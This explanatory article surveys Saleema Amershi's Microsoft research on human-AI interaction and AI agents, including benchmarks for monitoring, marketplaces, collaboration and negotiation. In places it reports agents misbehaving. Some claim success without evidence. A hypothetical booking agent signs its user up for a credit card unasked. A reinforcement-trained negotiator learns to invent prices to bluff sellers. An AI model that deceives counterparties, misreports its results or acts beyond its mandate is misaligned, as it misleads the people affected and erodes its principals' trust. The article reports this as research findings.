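One set of requirements is very close to "planning to fail". Teams must identify predictable failures, including false positives and false negatives, and work out how these would affect people. If a failure is likely to harm someone, the team must design the system to prevent it where possible. If the team can't prevent it, they must build a fallback and estimate how long people would need to start using it. The people in charge of a system must also be able to understand when and how to override it.

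Engineers were planning for failure long before modern AI, and the Standard recommends one of their established methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. These rules therefore may not come from Amershi's work, and the three direct references to the Guidelines are better evidence of her influence than the resemblance is.

### Speed, policy and values

When the interviewer suggested in 2020 that groups like hers were putting the brakes on AI, Amershi said they were partly pressing the brakes and partly the accelerator. Careful work might slow a team down, but better methods could help it move quickly and safely. She mentioned that early designs are difficult to test. Designers often have a person secretly play the part of the software, but a person can't easily imitate an AI system's behavior, so teams have to wait for a working model before they can test the interface. The surveys that Li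 and colleagues later developed are one way to avoid that wait, since they need only a written description.

Better methods reduce the conflict between speed and care but do not remove it. A company may still have a product ready to sell before anyone has a good way to test it.

Amershi also wanted public policy on AI and thought industry and government should write it together, though she did not propose particular rules. She said that if either acted alone, the result would sometimes be "things that just don't work". For individual products, she wanted teams with a wider mix of backgrounds and skills.

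In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Maurice Jakesch, Amershi and two colleagues found that AI practitioners considered values such as fairness and privacy less important than the American public did. In *REAL ML* (2022), Jessie Smith, Amershi and three colleagues developed exercises to help machine learning researchers recognize and describe the limitations of their work.

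## What is she working on now?

According to Microsoft, Amershi's team now studies networks in which AI agents work with people and with each other. The *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* assumed one person using an AI feature inside a product, such as a spelling correction they could accept or ignore. An agent may instead work for an hour on its own, spend the person's money, or deal with someone else's agent. The person an agent acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics, where it also covers the clients of attorneys and financial advisers.

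### What people and agents need to tell each other

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), which lists Amershi third of eight authors, describes twelve problems that arise between one person and an agent. The user has to convey a goal, preferences about how to reach it, and what the agent should do differently next time. An agent that misunderstands the goal might plan a business trip as a vacation, with scenic flights and a resort far from the meetings.

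The agent has to show its user what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether it has caused any side effects and whether it has reached the goal. An agent booking a flight, for example, might surprise its user by also signing them up for a credit card to get a discount.

The other four challenges affect communication in both directions: helping the user check the agent's work, behaving consistently, choosing the right level of detail, and deciding which past interactions matter. Some of these aims conflict. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that manages social media accounts reports so many small changes that its overwhelmed user misses the message that a post will now appear during a sensitive event. Bansal and colleagues suggested that agents ask permission before costly or irreversible actions and perhaps go ahead with the rest. That seems sensible, but it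 relies on the agent to recognize which actions need permission.

The paper draws on earlier research and its authors' experience of building agents, and reports no experiment. Two years later, *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists agents' uncertain understanding of people and poorly managed authority among the main difficulties.

### Tools for building and supervising agents

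Microsoft credits Amershi's team with creating the multi-agent software AutoGen "in collaboration with partners across AI Frontiers". The software later became the Microsoft Agent Framework. Amershi is the last of eight authors on *AutoGen Studio* (Dibia, Chen and colleagues, 2024), though she is not an author of the original AutoGen paper. *AutoGen Studio* presents a visual tool that lets developers put AutoGen agents together by dragging components around a screen, then test and debug them, all without writing code.

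In *Magentic-One*, Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used AutoGen to build a team of five agents. One operates a web browser, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The fifth, the Orchestrator, lists known facts and guesses, and writes a plan. After each step, it checks whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself and whether the team is making progress, then chooses which agent acts next. If the team stalls too often, the Orchestrator works out what went wrong and makes a new plan.

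Amershi was one of four program leads on Magentic-One, which completed 38% of the tasks in GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 32.8% in WebArena, a test of using websites. These scores were competitive in 2024, but they are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Magentic-One works alone until it finishes or runs out of attempts. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) adapted it so that a person can take part. For example, if an employee wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work, Magentic-UI lists the steps of its plan in ordinary sentences, then waits for the employee to correct the booking link or pick-up point and accept the plan. The employee can then watch the agent use the browser, take over to pick a different seat, and hand back control. The agent stops to ask for payment details and for approval of the booking. Afterwards, the employee can check what it did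 and save the plan to reuse.

This puts Amershi's advice about "planning to fail" into practice, since the person can notice a mistake and override it before it does any harm. But supervision takes time, and Mozannar and colleagues acknowledged that people and AI had often been found to do worse together than separately. They told the Orchestrator to ask the user for help only after the other agents had failed. They chose this rule by trying the system out, because they had no objective measure of when to interrupt someone.

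Some tasks, such as buying concert tickets when they go on sale, consist mostly of waiting, and an agent that keeps reloading the page in the meantime wastes money. In *SentinelBench*, Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), again with Amershi as the last author, tested agents on 100 monitoring tasks on ten imitation websites. One task was to watch a jobs page and apply if a new listing mentioned a certain piece of software. In 20 tasks the event never happened, which revealed which agents gave up early or claimed success without evidence.

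The researchers compared two ways of waiting. The simpler tool pauses the agent for a set number of seconds. The other compares the page's text with an earlier copy every second and calls the model only when something has changed. GPT-5.4 completed 68% of the tasks with the first tool, at a median cost of $1.17 per task, and 75% with the second, at $0.23. When the team stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56% with the first tool, at $4.65, and 69% with the second, at $0.48. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model completed slightly under half of the original tasks with either tool.

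Maldaner and colleagues saw little downside to the second tool, but GPT-5.4 did better with simple pauses (60% against 50%) on tasks where the agent had to keep acting while it watched, such as opening each new message. The difference is only about four tasks, so it could be chance. The researchers also used artificial timing for events, and a different strategy might work better on a real website.

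### Agents that trade with each other

A person using Magentic-UI can watch the agent work, but when the other side also uses an agent, the result depends on a conversation between the agents that neither person may see. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market of this kind, with Amershi as principal investigator. Customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The businesses were fictional Mexican restaurants and contractors, and the larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

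Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. A purchase was worth nothing unless it met every requirement. The researchers valued a complete match at twice the average price of the items and subtracted what the customer paid. If the items cost $20 on average, a customer who got everything for $18 gained $22, while one who paid $18 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they wanted lost $18. The researchers added up these gains and losses to get the market's "consumer welfare".

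The team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models. When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With a more realistic search tool, going from 3 results to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Sonnet 4, although GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

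The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They did so up to 93% of the time according to *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a May 2026 Microsoft post, and 60% to 100% of the time in the original paper, depending on the model and the type of business. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The paper's abstract describes a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding quickly, but this does not hold for every model. Among contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer about 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%).

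If real agents behaved like this, a business would gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices. But accepting the first offer does little harm when all the offers are good, which may be why GPT-4.1 did so well with the ideal search tool. Bansal and colleagues suggested that the habit becomes harmful when a long list leads an agent to contact poorly matched businesses. They compared the agents with simple rules, such as always buying from the cheapest business with the right items, and included no human shoppers, so the study can't show whether people would have compared offers more carefully.

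### Agents that work together

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested agents that had every reason to share information, unlike buyers and sellers, who have reasons to hide it from each other. Tim Davidson led the study during an internship at Microsoft, and Amershi is the third of its six authors.

The researchers generated six-by-six mazes and made two copies of each, hiding about half the squares in one copy and the rest in the other. Each agent saw one copy. The two could write to each other however they liked, but had to agree on every move. For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, with either the full map or both half-maps. A lone agent with both half-maps has the same information as a pair, so comparing the two mainly shows how much is lost in communication.

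Pairs earned credit for partial progress. For example, if the shortest route had eight steps and a pair got within two steps of the goal, it scored (8 − 2) / 8 = 0.75.

Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3. Nearly all did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than when working alone. The drop was especially large for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones. Some failures had ordinary causes, as when one copy of Grok 3 gave the row of each square first and the other assumed the column came first.

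The opening message mattered a great deal. OpenAI's o3 usually began well, by defining its coordinates and asking for the missing squares. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 wrote first and 0.62 if it wrote second, partly because o3 copied its partner's vaguer style when it wrote second. Weaker models also did much better when o3 wrote just their first message, even though o3 had seen only half the map and could not have given away the route.

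Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gap is wider in real work than in mazes. It could also be narrower, because developers can give their agents a fixed message format, which the experiment deliberately left out. The researchers reply that nobody can design a format for every situation or make other people's agents use it. This argument is strong for agents from different companies but weaker for a team of agents that one company controls.

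In April 2026, Amershi's team tested a network of more than 100 agents and found that some failures appear only when agents interact. Microsoft later warned that behavior that does limited harm between two agents, such as accepting a poor deal, could add up to widespread losses in a network.

### Negotiating for a principal

SocialReasoning-Bench, which Amershi's team released in May 2026, tests how well an agent represents one person against another. In one set of tasks, the agent schedules a meeting for its principal, and in the other it buys a product. Microsoft designed the tasks so that the two sides always wanted opposite things but could always reach a deal. The main score, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its principal. For a purchase, this is:

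outcome optimality = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

Suppose the buyer would pay at most $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60. They have $40 of value to divide. If they agree on $90, the buyer's agent scores (100 − 90) / (100 − 60) = 0.25. The buyer has paid less than the limit, but the seller has taken three quarters of the value. A price of $60 would score 1, and $100 would score 0. For meetings, the score shows where the agreed time falls between the principal's worst and best options among the times both people had free.

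The second score, due diligence, measures how the agent negotiated, because an agent can get a good deal by luck, for instance if the other side makes a generous first offer. At each decision, the software compares the agent's choice with that of a fixed "reasonable agent", which gathers information first, opens with a position that favors its principal, and concedes only after trying better options. The score is the proportion of choices that match.

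Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. The code is public, and its documentation, Microsoft's *Social Reasoning Bench*, explains how to run the tests on another model.

The agents almost always booked the meeting or completed the purchase, but often on poor terms. In the marketplace, all four models had average outcome scores at or near zero. GPT-4.1 scored below 0.5 on both measures in 95% of purchases, while the other three usually negotiated diligently but still got bad prices. Scheduling went better, with both scores at least 0.5 in more than half of the tasks for every model and in 90% for Gemini 3 Flash. Microsoft also wrote that scheduling outcomes averaged below the midpoint, which is hard to reconcile with the Gemini figure unless the two come from different versions of the test.

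Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best result helped only somewhat. GPT-5.4 improved most, by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in purchases, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

Microsoft listed several limits of the benchmark. It treats every opponent alike, although pushing hard for a convenient time may be unwise when the other person is a senior executive. Each task involves only two agents, which have not dealt with each other before and won't again, and every task is in English and set in American business. Outcome optimality also requires a clear range of possible deals, which doesn't exist for a task like writing a sensitive message.

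The scores are also easy to misread, because the buyer's and seller's scores in a purchase add up to 1. Two equally good agents would average about 0.5 each, and better agents could not bring both scores close to 1. A buyer's score near zero is still bad, because the buyer's agent has given the seller almost everything.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) raises the further objection that a language model plays the other side, so the results depend on which model it is. Microsoft used Gemini 3 Flash as the opponent every time, which makes the comparison between models fairer but also means that Gemini negotiated against itself.

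### Training better negotiators

Since instructions helped so little, the team tried training. Microsoft's profile of Amershi calls this work "Strategic Negotiators", which is almost certainly the August 2026 paper *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues), since the title matches and Amershi is one of its six authors. The paper argues that the training that makes chatbots agreeable and open also makes them poor representatives. The team used a training method called SocialRL on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, training it mainly by reinforcement learning on six kinds of negotiation, including versions of the two in SocialReasoning-Bench. The reward depended only on the final deal.

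Training a separate copy of the model for each task raised its average score from 0.389 to 0.619. A single copy of this small model, trained on all six tasks in a carefully chosen order, scored 0.627, about the same as GPT-4.1 (0.625) and GPT-5.2 (0.613). The abstract compares the model with those two but leaves out GPT-5.5, which scored 0.708 in the paper's results.

In the marketplace transcripts, the model playing the buyer revealed its limit or budget in 62% of its opening messages before training, and its first offer averaged 96% of that limit. After training, its first offer averaged 36% of the limit, and it almost never revealed the figure. In scheduling, a version without scheduling practice booked a meeting 92% of the time, but got the principal's best available time in only 16% of games. Training on scheduling raised that to 38%, but the share of games that ended with a meeting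 fell to 74%, a drawback for principals who would rather have an inconvenient meeting than none.

GPT-4.1 scored 0.804 in this version of the marketplace but near zero in the original benchmark. The two scores are not directly comparable because Hua and colleagues adapted the task and used several opponents. Still, such a large difference supports the objection that these scores depend heavily on the set-up, and it is a reason to be careful about calling a model good or bad at negotiating in general.

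The trained model also learned to bluff. When haggling over secondhand goods, it often justified a low offer by citing the prices of similar items. The researchers had given it no such prices, so it had made some of them up. Hua and colleagues called this a limitation. It was predictable, because a reward based only on the deal does not encourage honesty. Amershi said in 2020 that teams should think about everyone a system affects, which here includes the seller. The buyer the agent represents may also suffer if the seller finds out and refuses to deal with the agent again, but a test of separate, one-time negotiations cannot measure that harm.
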